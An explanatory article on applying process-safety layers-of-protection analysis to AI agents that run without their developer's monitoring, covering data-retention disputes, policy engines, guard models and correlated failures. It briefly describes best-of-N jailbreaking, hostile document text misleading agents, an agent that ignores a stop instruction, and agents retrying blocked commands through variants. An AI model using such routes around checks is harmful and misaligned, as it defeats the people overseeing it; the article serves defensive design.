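# Independent safety layers for AI agents that run without outside monitoring

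## Why some agents run out of their developer's sight

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An independent safety layer is a safeguard that can stop a harmful course of action by itself, regardless of what caused it or what the other safeguards do. The idea comes from process safety, the engineering discipline that aims to prevent explosions and other accidents at chemical plants. It is especially relevant to agents that nobody outside the user's organisation can monitor.

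The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, finds the tool requests in that text, runs them, and returns the results to the model as new input. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The model writes a request to open the error log, and the harness opens the file and returns its contents. The model then writes a request to change a line of code, and the harness changes it. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or somebody stops it. Apart from influencing whoever reads its answers, which is a different problem, a model can act only through its tools, so ordinary software could block each action before it runs. Most of the hope for local safeguards rests on this ability to block actions.

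An agent's model and tools often run in different places. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company, and the harness sends each request there over the network. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists the tools for operating-system commands and text editing as running in the customer's environment. So an agent can delete files on a law firm's own machines while its model runs in a distant data centre. The developer's systems receive the model's request to delete the files and whatever the harness reports back, but the developer cannot observe the machines directly.

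### What a developer can see and do from the centre

In central monitoring, an agent's developer or another party outside the user's organisation inspects the agent's activity. Hosted models are normally monitored this way. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses.

The main argument for keeping such records is that some misuse does not show in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation looks like one odd request on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product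 policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented by Anthropic, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

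Those examples all start with a person who means harm, but an agent that goes wrong by itself can leave equally scattered traces. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, a fault that may become apparent only as a task unfolds. A developer with many customers should also be able to recognise faults that any one customer would put down to bad luck. For example, if a new model version deleted the wrong folder once in every hundred thousand tasks, a firm that ran a thousand tasks would have about a 1% chance of encountering the fault, while a developer whose model handled a million tasks a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

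A provider can also stop a hosted model remotely. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, records that Anthropic withdrew its strongest hosted models on the evening of June 12, 2026, under pressure from the US government, and restored access to Claude Fable 5 on July 1. Every agent built on those models lost the part that chooses its actions, no matter whose machines ran its tools.

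Central monitoring is an incomplete safeguard even for hosted agents. Searching weeks of records for patterns comes too late to stop the first destructive command, so a hosted agent, like an isolated one, needs a safeguard that can catch that command as it happens. But monitoring does let the developer link events across sessions, compare activity across customers and shut off an agent with a switch the user can't reach. The developer loses some or all of these abilities when an agent runs in isolation.

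### Three degrees of isolation

Strictly, an agent is isolated if no outside party can inspect its activity, either because of privacy rules or because it runs on the user's own machines. In practice, organisations limit outside inspection to varying degrees.

The arrangement that limits a developer's view least is a hosted model whose provider keeps no records. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, Anthropic agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after the response is returned. Customers have to request ZDR, and OpenAI grants it only after approval. The provider's computers still process every prompt, and automated classifiers, programs that sort exchanges into acceptable and suspicious, can still judge each exchange as it happens. But the provider can no longer compare today's request with last week's.

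ZDR also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner marks them as possible child sexual abuse material. Some functions can't work without storage. Anthropic's hosted code-execution tool, for example, retains data for up to 30 days, and the interface does not block ZDR customers from using it, so someone building an agent can use a tool that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. The provider also keeps most of its powers to intervene. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including that of customers who have ZDR on its strongest models. The provider can refuse a request, cut off an account or withdraw the model. Inside the customer's organisation, whoever runs the harness can see all of the agent's requests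 and results if logging is switched on.

The provider of a hosted model can also leave the records with the customer. Prompts and responses then go into storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys, and the provider's automated systems search them there for patterns across sessions. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing both work this way, broadly. The customer's security staff can read all the records, but the provider's staff cannot. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* fairly objects that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises, since a program of the provider's has to decrypt the records to search them. The provider can still refuse requests and withdraw the model, but the customer's own staff do most of the work of investigating a suspicious pattern.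 A fault spread thinly over many customers is probably harder to find this way, because each store holds only one customer's records and little more than an alert leaves it.

Developers have the least sight of an agent when its model runs on the user's own machine. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download. An organisation can then run the model, harness and tools itself, without sending the developer any prompts. The developer has no account to suspend, and its classifiers don't screen the agent's activity unless the user installs them. The developer can publish a corrected version or a warning, but the old file keeps working, and someone has to carry any update or warning to a machine with no network connection.

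Only people with access to the machine can see or stop such an agent. In a large firm, that may be a security department with its own logs and authority. A lawyer who works alone on a laptop both wants the job finished and is the only person who could check how the agent is doing it.

### Why organisations accept the loss

*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration by the AI company Perplexity in which a lawyer working on a Mac has to update a draft brief using privileged case files, which must stay confidential. A model in the cloud breaks the task into parts. One agent collects public case law from the web, while a smaller open-weight model on the Mac handles the case files. For the local model, Perplexity recommends its own version of Qwen3.6 35B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before anything leaves the Mac, a classifier looks for names, account numbers and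 other secrets, and if it finds any, the user decides whether to share them.

This was a vendor's demonstration, not a test. The agent was only partly isolated because a cloud model still planned the work, but the local half's situation is close to that of a fully isolated agent. A sandbox and a permission prompt separate the Qwen model from the rest of the lawyer's computer. The sandbox restricts what the agent's tools can reach, and the prompt asks the user for permission when the sandbox blocks something. Jon Staff, who leads the engineering team for Perplexity's Mac software, said the company does not currently allow unrestricted execution, but that he would not be surprised if it one day did for certain people.

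Other kinds of work have similar rules about who may see the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. It also notes that a business that hires another company to hold its data may have to notify all of its customers and amend its contracts. Trade secrets raise the same difficulty even without a special law. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the questions would have entered Anthropic's records. Classified work is the most restricted, since it is commonly done on networks cut off from the public internet, where a hosted commercial model can't be used regardless of the contract terms.

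Records can also end up in places that neither party intended. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep conversations due for deletion, including some that users had already erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had no records of theirs to keep. For a cautious lawyer or doctor, this is a stronger argument for isolation than any promise about staff access.

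Privacy law does not always forbid suppliers from storing customer data, though customers sometimes suggest that it does. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storage of their data would violate privacy frameworks and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. This looks too strong as a general claim, because the regulation allows a supplier to store personal data for a defined purpose under a suitable contract. US health law is similar. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for patient data that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers that they do not also need zero data retention (ZDR). But the arrangement excludes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so a hospital may well have a lawful way to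 send patient records to a hosted model but not to the agent it wanted to use.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Under a new rule, Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs from both models for at least 30 days, with no zero data retention (ZDR) option on any platform, including those of its cloud partners. By default, no employee could read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in controlled circumstances, such as when automated systems had flagged it, and each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter.

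Customers objected immediately. On June 10 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the rule. Microsoft does offer the model to its own customers as an optional preview, with a notice that the model's provider controls the retained data. Businesses that already had ZDR contracts had to accept an exception and turn retention on, or do without the new models.

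In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". On August 19 OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed its own system for monitoring without staff access. By September 1 Anthropic had announced a system that would let customers hold the records themselves, and said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was ready. Anthropic's system reached public beta in November.

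Willing's headline is only partly right that Anthropic is dropping the requirement. The 30-day record remains the default for the strongest models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. The change for eligible customers is in who holds that record. OpenAI's promise is also qualified, since the company may withdraw ZDR for specific customers and models where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

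The two companies agreed throughout that checking one exchange at a time misses serious dangers, but they disagreed about whose storage should hold the longer record. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Still, Anthropic held to its view for most of a summer despite losing some sales, which lends its position some credibility.

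The compromise also requires a provider, which an agent running on downloaded weights doesn't have. Its owner can install a program to search the agent's records for patterns, but that program is one more local safeguard, with nobody outside to notice when it fails. Local safeguards therefore have to do the work that central monitoring did. They have to refuse a bad action before it takes effect, connect events that are days apart, and stop the agent when nobody outside can.

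It is harder to tell whether those safeguards work, because central monitoring was also a way to count failures. An isolated office sees few incidents and can't compare its records with those of other offices. A year without incidents may mean that the safeguards held, or that nothing tested them. This raises the questions of what such an office must do locally to limit its agent and how anyone would know that it works.

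## How process safety counts protective layers

Chemical plant operators have the same difficulty as the isolated office, since the accident they most fear may never have happened at their site. They can still estimate how often each step towards the accident occurs and multiply the estimates. The result is only as accurate as those estimates, but people can measure, test or at least argue about most of them.

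Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simple method of this kind. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Some of the companies only wanted a quick way to decide which hazards deserved a fuller study. Britain adopted LOPA for fuel depots after an overfilled petrol tank at Buncefield led to a huge explosion in 2005. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the rules with the industry in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

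### A petrol tank, step by step

A LOPA starts with one scenario, meaning one bad outcome and the events that could lead to it. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses the overflow of a tank that receives petrol from ships. In calm air, the spilled petrol can form a large vapour cloud that can explode. A leak through the tank's floor would need its own analysis. Chambers, who works for the regulator, chose numbers typical of the studies that companies had submitted, but warns that neither Chambers nor the regulator endorses them for use elsewhere.

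The analyst then lists the initiating events, the faults or errors that could start the sequence, and estimates how often each occurs in a year. On this tank, a control-room operator relies on an automatic level gauge to decide when to stop filling. The gauge can stick or read low. Staff can open the valves to the wrong tank or miscalculate the spare room in the right one. The ship can send too much, or the tank's inlet valve can fail to close. For a human error, the yearly frequency is the chance of the error on each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per year. Chambers puts the chance of choosing the wrong tank at 1 in 200. With 50 fills a year, the frequency is 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years.

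The calculation for equipment is slightly different, because a gauge can fail at any time but the failure only matters while the tank is filling. Each fill takes 24 hours, so the tank is filling for 1,200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.137 of the time. A gauge that fails once in ten years therefore starts an overfill 0.0137 times a year. This calculation assumes someone would notice a broken gauge before the next fill began.

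The first protective layer is an alarm, driven by the gauge, that prompts the control-room operator to stop the transfer. The second is a field operator who checks the level at set intervals by separate means. The third is a trip, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor, which stops the flow if the level gets much too high. A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when it has to act, and Chambers gives each of the three a PFD of 0.1. The alarm gets a PFD of 1, which means no credit, against two of the initiating events. One is a gauge that reads low, because it will not set off its own alarm. The other is a failed inlet valve, presumably because an operator who answered the alarm would try to close that same valve.

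Some overfills end without an explosion for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Engineers call these factors conditional modifiers. Chambers assumes a 0.8 chance that the cloud grows large before anything ignites it and a 0.03 chance that the air is calm enough, for a combined chance of 0.024.

In slightly simplified notation, the Health and Safety Executive puts all of this into one formula:

f = Σ (F × E × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × M)

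Here f is the yearly frequency of the accident, and Σ sums over all the initiating events. For each event, F is its yearly frequency, E is the chance that conditions allow it to lead to the accident (such as the share of the year spent filling), the PFDs are those of the layers that protect against it, and M is the product of the conditional modifiers. For the tank, the sum is as follows.

| Initiating event | Times a year (F × E) | PFD of alarm | PFD of field check | PFD of trip | Explosions per million years |
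|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0137 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.29 |
| Staff open valves to the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| Staff miscalculate the spare room | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Total | | | | | 21.95 |

The analyst compares the total with a target. Chambers sets the target at 0.1 explosions per million years because the blast could kill people outside the site. The tank's current total of 21.95 is about 220 times the target, so it needs a further safeguard with a PFD of at most 0.1 ÷ 21.95, or 0.00456. Engineering standards sort such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in the second, so the safeguard must be a SIL 2 system.

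Adding up all the causes matters because an analyst who took the five events one at a time and designed for the worst would have arrived at a PFD of 0.0167, which is only SIL 1. Chambers has seen many studies that considered a single cause.

The simple arithmetic can make the result look more certain than it is. The 2007 edition of the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* works through a similar tank that passes, with 0.51 fatal explosions per million years against a target of 1. Its conditional modifiers multiply to 0.0048, so they reduce the calculated risk more than two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each would. One modifier is a 0.4 chance that nobody sees or smells the overflow in time to stop it. Without that assumption, the total rises to about 1.3 and the tank misses the target. The stricter 2009 edition gives no credit for occasional,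 informal checks and tells analysts to repeat the calculation with different inputs to find out which ones decide the result.

### Rare demands and frequent ones

Most plant equipment fails because of faults that persist from one demand to the next, so a PFD of 0.1 usually doesn't mean an independent 10% chance of failure each time. A shut-off valve that stands idle for years can seize without anybody noticing, and it will then fail every time until somebody finds the fault. Staff look for such hidden faults with proof tests, for example by raising liquid to the sensor and checking that the valve closes.

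If a device breaks at a steady rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The PFD is then about λ × T ÷ 2, ignoring repair time. Testing twice as often halves the PFD. A layer usually has several parts and fails if any one of them fails, so their PFDs roughly add up. In an example with invented figures and yearly tests, the Health and Safety Executive adds 0.00303 for a sensor, 0.00071 for the unit that interprets its signal and 0.00003 for a valve, to get about 0.0038.

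That reasoning holds only while demands, the occasions on which the layer has to act, are rarer than the tests. Suppose a trip breaks silently twice in every million hours. With yearly tests, its PFD is about 0.009. If the tank needs the trip once in ten years, the trip will let an overfill through about once in 1,100 years. But if the level reaches the trip every day, an overfill follows within a day of the trip breaking, long before the next test. Overfills then happen as often as the trip breaks, once in 57 years, and yearly testing hardly helps.

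The standards therefore grade protective systems in two ways. For rare demands, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers calculate the required PFD from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. For frequent or continuous demands, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which in this case equals the accident rate. PR electronics, a maker of signal equipment, gives the boundary as one demand a year. The PFD bands below appear in a table by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, and the hourly bands are those of the international standard IEC 61508.

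| Level | Up to one demand a year: PFD | More frequent or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On the failure figures alone, the trip that fails twice in a million hours would reach SIL 2 on a tank where it is rarely needed, but only SIL 1 on a tank where it is needed daily. A plant therefore has to keep counting the demands on its trip. The official guidelines to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, warn that a system may need a different SIL if demands are more frequent than its designers assumed. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) reprints the guidelines in full.

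### Why a low failure rate is not enough for an SIL

According to the automation company ABB, a safety function must meet three conditions to earn a rating such as SIL 2. First, it must fail rarely enough, which for SIL 2 means in fewer than one test in a hundred. Second, its hardware needs a suitable architecture, which depends on how many faults it can suffer and still work, and on what share of its failures leave the plant safe. Third, it needs systematic capability, which concerns how people designed and built it.

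The extra conditions exist because wear is only one cause of failure. A valve's seal wears out unpredictably, and a failure rate describes this well. A programming mistake is present from the first day and takes effect whenever particular circumstances arise. If they didn't arise during the recorded period, the mistake won't appear in the record. Rare demands make this worse, because a trip that has to act once in ten years may act only two or three times before the plant scraps it.

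The standard therefore regulates how people develop and run a protective system as well as the system itself. IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces in its 2003 version, covers the system from the first concept through design, operation and maintenance to decommissioning, with separate requirements for its software. Under the Bureau's guidelines, somebody independent of the project should also assess the system at least once before the hazard is present. These steps give people several chances to find mistakes in a design, though they don't prove that none remain. They are probably the best available substitute for a failure record that would take centuries to collect.

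### What counts as an independent protection layer

The LOPA formula includes a separate PFD for a safeguard only if it is an independent protection layer, which excludes many useful safeguards. The Health and Safety Executive requires such a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. Engineers often add that it must be specific to the hazard, which the British guidance calls relevance to the scenario.

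Whether a safeguard counts as a protective layer depends on the hazard being analysed. A bund, a wall built around a tank to catch spills, can count in an analysis of pollution because it may keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it doesn't count in an analysis of explosions because it doesn't prevent a vapour cloud.

An effective layer must detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level sensor with a bell is only part of a layer, which also needs a person or device to close a valve. Written procedures fail this test because a document cannot detect a hazard or close a valve. Analysts count good procedures only in the reliability they assume for the people who follow them.

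A layer is independent if it shares no sensor, valve, person or other part with another layer or with the initiating event. The simplest form of LOPA counts two layers that share a part as one. A more detailed analysis can accept "sufficient" independence, but only after a study of how each part might fail. Chambers' example seems to give too much credit for independence. The field operator who finds the level too high stops the flow by setting off the trip, which is also the third layer, so both layers fail if the trip's valve has seized. Treating them as one layer would make the total ten times higher, and the missing safeguard would have to reach SIL 3.

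The Health and Safety Executive pointed out a similar weakness in its own 2007 example, where both layers relied on operators and a single emergency might distract them. It offered a second version with an automatic shut-off valve. Layers with separate parts may still not be independent, since a common-cause failure such as a power cut can disable several at once.

A layer is auditable if people can check that it still works as well as the analysis assumed. The Health and Safety Executive wants the owner to know how the layer could deteriorate, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks happen. For a trip, this means testing everything from the sensor to the valve and recording the results in writing. It also means controlling overrides, the settings that switch a protective system off. Staff should not use them while a tank is filling, and if they have to, the override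 needs an authorised signature and a time limit.

### Why the ordinary control system gets little credit

The ordinary control system runs the plant from day to day. On the tank, it consists of the gauge and its alarms, the valves, and the operators who use them. It ends nearly every fill safely, while the trip may go years without acting. LOPA nevertheless gives the ordinary control system very little credit as a safeguard.

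If something else caused the problem, the control system can count as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 at best, which reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. If the control system itself caused the problem, the cautious approach is to give it no credit. The Health and Safety Executive allows a less cautious analyst to claim one layer from it, with the same limit, after showing that the part providing the protection is sufficiently separate from the part that failed. The limit also applies to any instrumented protection that does not meet IEC 61511. The alarm and the trip in Chambers' example both get their PFD of 0.1 from this rule, not from measurement.

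Unless the whole control system meets the standard, an analyst who treats its failure as the initiating event must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years, even if the plant's own data show a lower rate. According to the guidance, this is because small changes to ordinary control equipment and its software may not be reviewed as rigorously as changes to a safety system. A record from before such a change may not apply to the current system.

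The rule is crude because it gives an excellent control system the same credit as a merely decent one, which an owner who has spent heavily on controls may resent. But it prevents an analyst from counting the same control twice, once as the reason trouble seldom starts and again as the reason it stops. Owners who want more credit can add a separate layer or build one to the standard.

### The same terms applied to an agent

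Nobody seems to have published a LOPA of an agent that runs on its user's own machine. The terms are therefore adapted here, and process engineers or AI developers might reasonably apply some of them differently. The policy engine in the table is ordinary software that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules.

| Term | Petrol tank | Local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | Gauge, alarms, valves and operators | The model, with its training and instructions |
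| Initiating event | Staff open valves to the wrong tank | The model misreads its task, or hostile text in a document misleads it |
| Demand | The level rises too high | The model proposes a harmful action |
| Protection layer | Trip with its own sensor and valve | Policy engine or sandbox that the agent cannot alter |
| Proof test | Raise liquid to the sensor and check that the flow stops | Submit a forbidden action and check that nothing happens |
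| Safe state | Flow stopped | Usually "stopped, with changes undone" |

If the model is treated as the ordinary control system, its training earns it little credit as a protective layer. A well-trained model handles most tasks properly and refuses many harmful requests, much as good operators complete most fills safely. Under the process industry's rule, this good behaviour would count as at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and as nothing in a scenario that begins with the model's own mistake. Asking the same model to check its command before running it would not add a separate layer. An instruction such as "never delete client files" would count as a written procedure, which may make the model more reliable but cannot block a deletion.

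The limit does not have to be exactly ten, but the reasons for it apply to models at least as strongly as to gauges. A new version of the model or a few altered lines in its instructions can change its behaviour. Testers can put a model through thousands of dangerous requests in a day, which is far more evidence than a fuel depot ever collects about its gauge, and a developer could argue that this makes the limit unfair to models. But the tests only cover situations that somebody thought to try.

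The idea of a demand carries over well, because the harness can check each action before running it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes deployments that check actions with fixed rules, AI judges and sometimes a human reviewer, and that justify combining these layers by multiplying their miss rates. In its test material, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, an assumption the study set out to test, both would miss only about 1.4%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the three layers of a care robot illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Figures like these could serve as rough PFDs, but a LOPA also needs a yearly frequency for each initiating event and a target to compare the result with.

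The frequency depends heavily on how much work the agent does. If the agent makes one wrong deletion in every hundred thousand tasks, as in the earlier example, an office that gives it a thousand tasks a year should expect one such demand per century. An office that gives it a thousand tasks a day should expect between three and four a year, which is past the boundary for rare demands. The other column of the SIL table would then apply, even though the software and the kind of machine are the same.

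Neither column fits software perfectly. A policy engine that someone has accidentally switched off resembles a seized valve, since every harmful action gets through until a test reveals the fault. The formula for hidden faults applies, with the advantage that a proof test of software takes almost no effort and can run every hour. But a working policy engine can also lack a rule for a particular command. That fault resembles a design mistake, because it lets the same command through every time and a test that uses a different command will not find it.

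Demands from an agent can also come in bursts. When a safeguard blocks a command, the harness normally reports this to the model, which may then propose a variant. If a check misses one harmful command in ten, and its misses are independent, the probability that at least one of ten variants gets through is about 65%. Counting the ten variants as one demand with a PFD of 0.1 would underestimate that probability as 10%. It seems safer to count each variant separately, or to have the safeguard stop the whole task after the first blocked action.

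Targets for how often a failure can be tolerated are harder to find for an agent in a law firm than for a petrol tank. British guidance contains tables of tolerable frequencies for deaths and pollution, but the Health and Safety Executive notes that no national framework exists for damage to a company's reputation or finances, and leaves those targets to the company. Most of the harm that an agent could do in a law firm is reputational or financial, so the firm would have to decide for itself how often it could accept a leaked case file.

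The safe state is the hardest part of process safety to apply to AI agents. A tank is usually safe once the flow stops, but even then a valve that closes too fast can send a pressure surge through the pipes and damage the hoses to the ship. The Health and Safety Executive therefore asks designers to prevent such surges, and makes the terminal's owner responsible for warning the shipping company that an automatic shutdown may happen at any time.

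Stopping an agent midway through a task can leave things worse than letting it finish. Suppose it is moving a firm's accounts to a new system and has deleted the old entries but not yet written the new ones, or it has cancelled one court booking but not yet made another. Stopping it then would cause the harm the safeguard was supposed to prevent. The safe state therefore has to include undoing the changes, which is feasible for files if the machine keeps a copy from before the task began. But a local copy cannot recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. For such actions, the safeguard has to act before the first step and check whether the agent will be able to finish the rest.

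## What theory says about combining layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies together the layers' probabilities of failure on demand, which gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Advice on protecting AI systems often includes no calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the fair complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on how often it fails when the others fail.

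### Three layers that each fail one time in ten

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions, and each is checked by a policy engine, a guard model (a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe) and a human reviewer. Each checker misses 100 actions, but any one of them can block an action, so an action causes harm only if all three miss it.

If each layer misses 10% of the actions it should stop and the layers fail independently, then out of 1,000 such actions, 100 get past the policy engine, ten of those get past the guard model, and one gets past the reviewer. The joint probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Independence requires that learning the policy engine missed an action gives no hint about whether the guard model will miss it too. Building the layers separately is not enough to ensure this.

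If nobody knows how the failures overlap, all three layers might miss the same 100 actions. The joint PFD would then be 0.1, the same as for one layer. It can't be higher, because any action that gets through must be among the 100 that each layer misses. At the other extreme, no action escapes all three layers and the joint PFD is zero. Mathematicians call these limits Boole–Fréchet bounds. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) explains that they are the best possible bounds for someone who has only the individual probabilities. An office that has tested each layer separately but never together can therefore guarantee only that the joint PFD is at most 0.1.

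Engineers usually try to estimate the overlap instead. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides each device's failures into those that it suffers alone and a fraction, β, that come from a cause it shares with the other devices. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every device at once. For n layers that each have a PFD of p, the joint PFD is then roughly:

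βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β at 0.1, all three layers miss the same ten actions in a thousand, and each misses another 90 on its own.

| Number of layers | Joint PFD if independent | Joint PFD if a tenth of failures are shared | Guaranteed limit if nothing is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1 |

If the layers fail independently, the third makes the office ten times safer. If they share a tenth of their failures, the third prevents only about 40% of the failures that two layers would let through, and adding more layers cannot bring the joint PFD below 0.01. Halving the shared fraction would bring the joint PFD of three layers to about 0.0059, whereas adding a fourth layer would only bring it to 0.0101. An owner who already has three such layers will therefore gain more by reducing the failures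 they share than by adding another layer.

### How much layers share

A β of one-tenth is realistic for industrial equipment and may even be too low. The 37-question checklist in IEC 61508 gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) instead uses about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It estimates β at 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. A 2013 industry handbook had put the same equipment at 5% to 7%.

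Those figures describe devices of the same kind, such as a set of shutdown valves with the same maintenance crew. A policy engine and a guard model have less in common, so they may share fewer failures. Two guard models probably share more failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found that two AI judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a set of fixed rules and one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1.

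Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several devices to it. Their examples include shared software, staff, procedures and location. For an agent, the root cause might be a misleading sentence in a document, and the coupling factor would be that both the agent and the guard model read it. Another coupling factor might be an administrator's account that can switch off both the sandbox and the policy engine. The owner can prevent the joint failure by removing either the root cause or the coupling factor.

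Layers can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose each of three layers misses 5% of the easy cases, which make up nine in ten harmful actions, and 55% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers err independently within each group, all three miss about 1.7% of harmful actions, which is 17 times the 0.1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. A long shell command that deletes files through an obscure option could be hard for a rule, a model and a tired human reviewer to judge.

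The timing of tests also affects the joint PFD. A device with hidden faults is most likely to be broken just before its next test, so devices tested on the same day are most likely to be broken at the same time. For two such devices, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula makes the independent part of the joint PFD a third higher than the product of the average PFDs. For three layers with an average PFD of 0.1 each, the same calculation gives 0.002 instead of 0.001. Staggering the tests removes this increase, and takes almost no effort for software.

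### A layer simple enough to be perfect

In one special case, probabilities for two safeguards can safely be multiplied without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex safeguard, which presumably contains faults, alongside one so simple and thoroughly analysed that an expert could plausibly call it perfect. The chance that both fail is at most the complex safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) multiplied by the probability that the simple one is not perfect.

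This works because a design is either perfect or not, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the simple safeguard is perfect, it never fails. If it is imperfect, the calculation uses the worst case, in which it fails every time the other does. Suppose a guard model misses one harmful message in ten, and an expert is 95% sure that a short rule blocking all outgoing connections has no faults. The chance that both fail is at most 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005.

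The 95% is a judgement, though, and an expert's doubts about the two safeguards can be linked. For example, an expert who has misunderstood how the agent reaches the network may be too optimistic about both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine this dependence between an assessor's beliefs in a later paper on such pairs of safeguards. Even so, the earlier result is a good reason to keep at least one local safeguard very simple.

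### Attacks that reach two layers

The failures discussed so far have been accidents. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds deliberate attacks to the method. Its example is a chemical reactor that could overflow, simulated at Qatar University with industrial control equipment. An ordinary control system keeps the liquid at the right level, and a separate safety system closes the inlet valve if the level gets too high.

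Engineers give the two systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies, so Tantawy and colleagues treat the systems' physical failures as independent. But the systems also exchange data over a network, so an intruder who takes over one may be able to reach the other.

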